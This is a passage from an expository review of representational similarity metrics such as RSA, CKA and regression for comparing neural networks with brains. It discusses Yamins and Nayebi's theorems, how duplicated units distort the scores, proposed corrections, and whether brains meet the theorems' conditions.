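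Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why a 2025 study by Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues reported a negative result for privileged axes in vision transformers. They say that the residual stream and the summary token are the wrong places to match numbers. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison on the hidden units.

### Why copied units change RSA and CKA

Even exact strong alignment does not guarantee a high score under RSA or CKA, because the theorems do not limit how many copies of each unit a network has. If we replace one unit with 100 identical copies and divide each copy's outgoing weights by 100, the next layer receives the same input as before. Linear regression can also make the same predictions, at least without a penalty on large weights.

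The table of dot products between stimuli does change. If f is a unit's list of responses to the stimuli, the unit contributes ffᵀ to the table. A hundred copies contribute 100ffᵀ, the same as one copy stretched tenfold, since (10f)(10f)ᵀ = 100ffᵀ. Replacing x2 with 100 copies therefore lowers CKA to 0.71 and Pearson RSA to 0.51, just as the tenfold stretch did in the four-stimulus example.

The scores can fall further if the two networks copy different units. Let one network have M copies of x1 and one of x2, while the other has one copy of x1 and M of x2. Then

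CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

CKA is 0.20 with ten copies and 0.02 with 100. Pearson RSA is already −0.34 with ten copies. Yet with suitable outgoing weights both networks compute the same function, and each can predict the other perfectly.

A high CKA score is more informative than a low one. Yamins and Nayebi prove that as linear CKA approaches 1, the regression error must approach zero. But the score may have to be extremely close to 1 to guarantee a small error. In the earlier example of two systems with 100 components, CKA was 0.99 although half of each system's variance was unrelated to the other system.

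The recording method can have the same effect as copying units. In many brain areas, neighbouring neurons respond alike, so an electrode array in one patch records many near-copies and misses other kinds of neuron. Suppose an area has nine patches that contribute equally to its geometry but in unrelated ways. A recording from one patch has a similarity of 1/√9, or 0.33, to the whole area, however many neurons it includes. A network that matched the whole area could still predict the recorded neurons well by regression. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between metrics that Soni and colleagues found.

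### Correcting for copies

The proposed correction builds on work by Marvin Theiss and colleagues (2026), as *Contravariance Theory* describes it. They listed changes to a network that alter its geometry but not its function, such as copying units, rescaling them or adding units whose effects cancel out. They then split the table of dot products into one part from the original units and another from the added ones. Yamins and Nayebi show that, for minimal networks and apart from rare coincidences, the function determines the set of original units.

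Their simpler correction keeps one copy of each distinct unit, scales its responses to length 1 and gives every unit equal weight. In the example with M copies, both networks reduce to x1 and x2, so the corrected RSA and CKA scores are 1. Under the theorem's conditions, exact weak alignment in adjacent layers gives a corrected score of 1.

The other correction gives more weight to units on which the next layer depends heavily. We can multiply a ReLU unit's responses by α without changing the network's function if we divide its outgoing weights by α. This correction chooses the α that minimises

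α²s + r²/α²,

where s is the sum of the unit's squared responses and r² is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If s is 1 and r is 4, the minimum is at α² = 4, so the unit's contribution to the table is four times as large as before.

*Representation Biases* gives independent support for not trusting the raw weights. It describes how networks can represent some features more strongly than others because of how complex those features are or how common they are in the training data, so a feature's variance is not always a good guide to its importance.

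The correction is much harder to apply to brains, because recordings don't include a neuron's outgoing weights and noise makes it difficult to tell which neurons are copies. No correction can restore a kind of neuron that the electrodes missed. Copies may also be useful in a brain. If 100 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them reduces the typical error tenfold. Removing the copies would then discard a real difference in how reliably two brains represent a feature.

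### Do brains and networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that on hard tasks, networks that meet the loosest standard, good task performance, must also meet the strictest, matching units. But the theorems start from linear agreement at the last layer, which good performance does not guarantee. Two networks can be equally accurate and make mistakes on different images. Nielsen and colleagues showed that even models with nearly identical output probabilities can have final representations far from linearly related. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points shared only about ten directions in a 64-unit layer near the output. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a harder task might produce closer agreement.

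A high score for predicting the brain from the network does not establish weak alignment either. Weak alignment requires a map that loses no information, so the brain must contain everything in the network's layer, and researchers would also have to predict the network from the brain. The theorems also apply to a unit's summed input before the activation function, while electrodes record something closer to a unit's output.

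We don't know whether brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour minimal brains because they use less energy. But the need to average out noise favours redundancy. Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons in a recorded population had nearly the same geometry as the full population. This suggests considerable redundancy, but the other neurons may still matter for features with little variance.

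The brain also does not necessarily solve the same task as the network. Monkeys use vision to reach, climb and recognise one another, as well as to categorise objects. Qian and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had decision variables less like those of monkeys. This is a problem for the theory if ImageNet accuracy measures success at the monkeys' task, but not if networks are becoming more specialised for a different one. Höfling and colleagues found that none of their 47 models matched a person's pattern of similarity between brain regions as well as another person's brain did. Convergence with the brain is therefore incomplete, at least for current models.

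Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right metric is "a bit moot". Their theorems support this conclusion for regression and unit matching when two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and agree closely enough. The choice still matters for uncorrected RSA and CKA, however hard the task is.

### Which metric should track behaviour?

According to the theory, differences in copying and scaling among networks that all solve a hard task affect RSA and CKA but not the networks' behaviour. Yamins and Nayebi therefore expect ridge regression to track behaviour better than either metric. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in their collection of 19 networks.

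Yamins and Nayebi reply that this collection included networks with random weights, which do not solve the task, so the theory does not apply to them. Training changes both geometry and behaviour, while regression can hide some of the change by reweighting features. Their explanation is plausible, because linear predictivity was especially poor at separating the trained networks from the untrained ones. But it explains a result that was already known, and the prediction still needs to be tested on trained networks alone.

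Such a test may be hard to interpret. If the theory is right, networks that solve a hard task should predict one another almost perfectly, which leaves little variation in the regression scores to compare with behaviour.

Varying the difficulty of the task would be more informative. Researchers could train networks of one design to sort the same photographs into 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 categories, then compare networks trained from different starting points. If the theory is right, unit matching should catch up with linear regression as the task gets harder. Ann Huang and colleagues did something similar with recurrent networks in a 2025 study, which Yamins and Nayebi cite. Harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar across starting points, even as their weights became more different.
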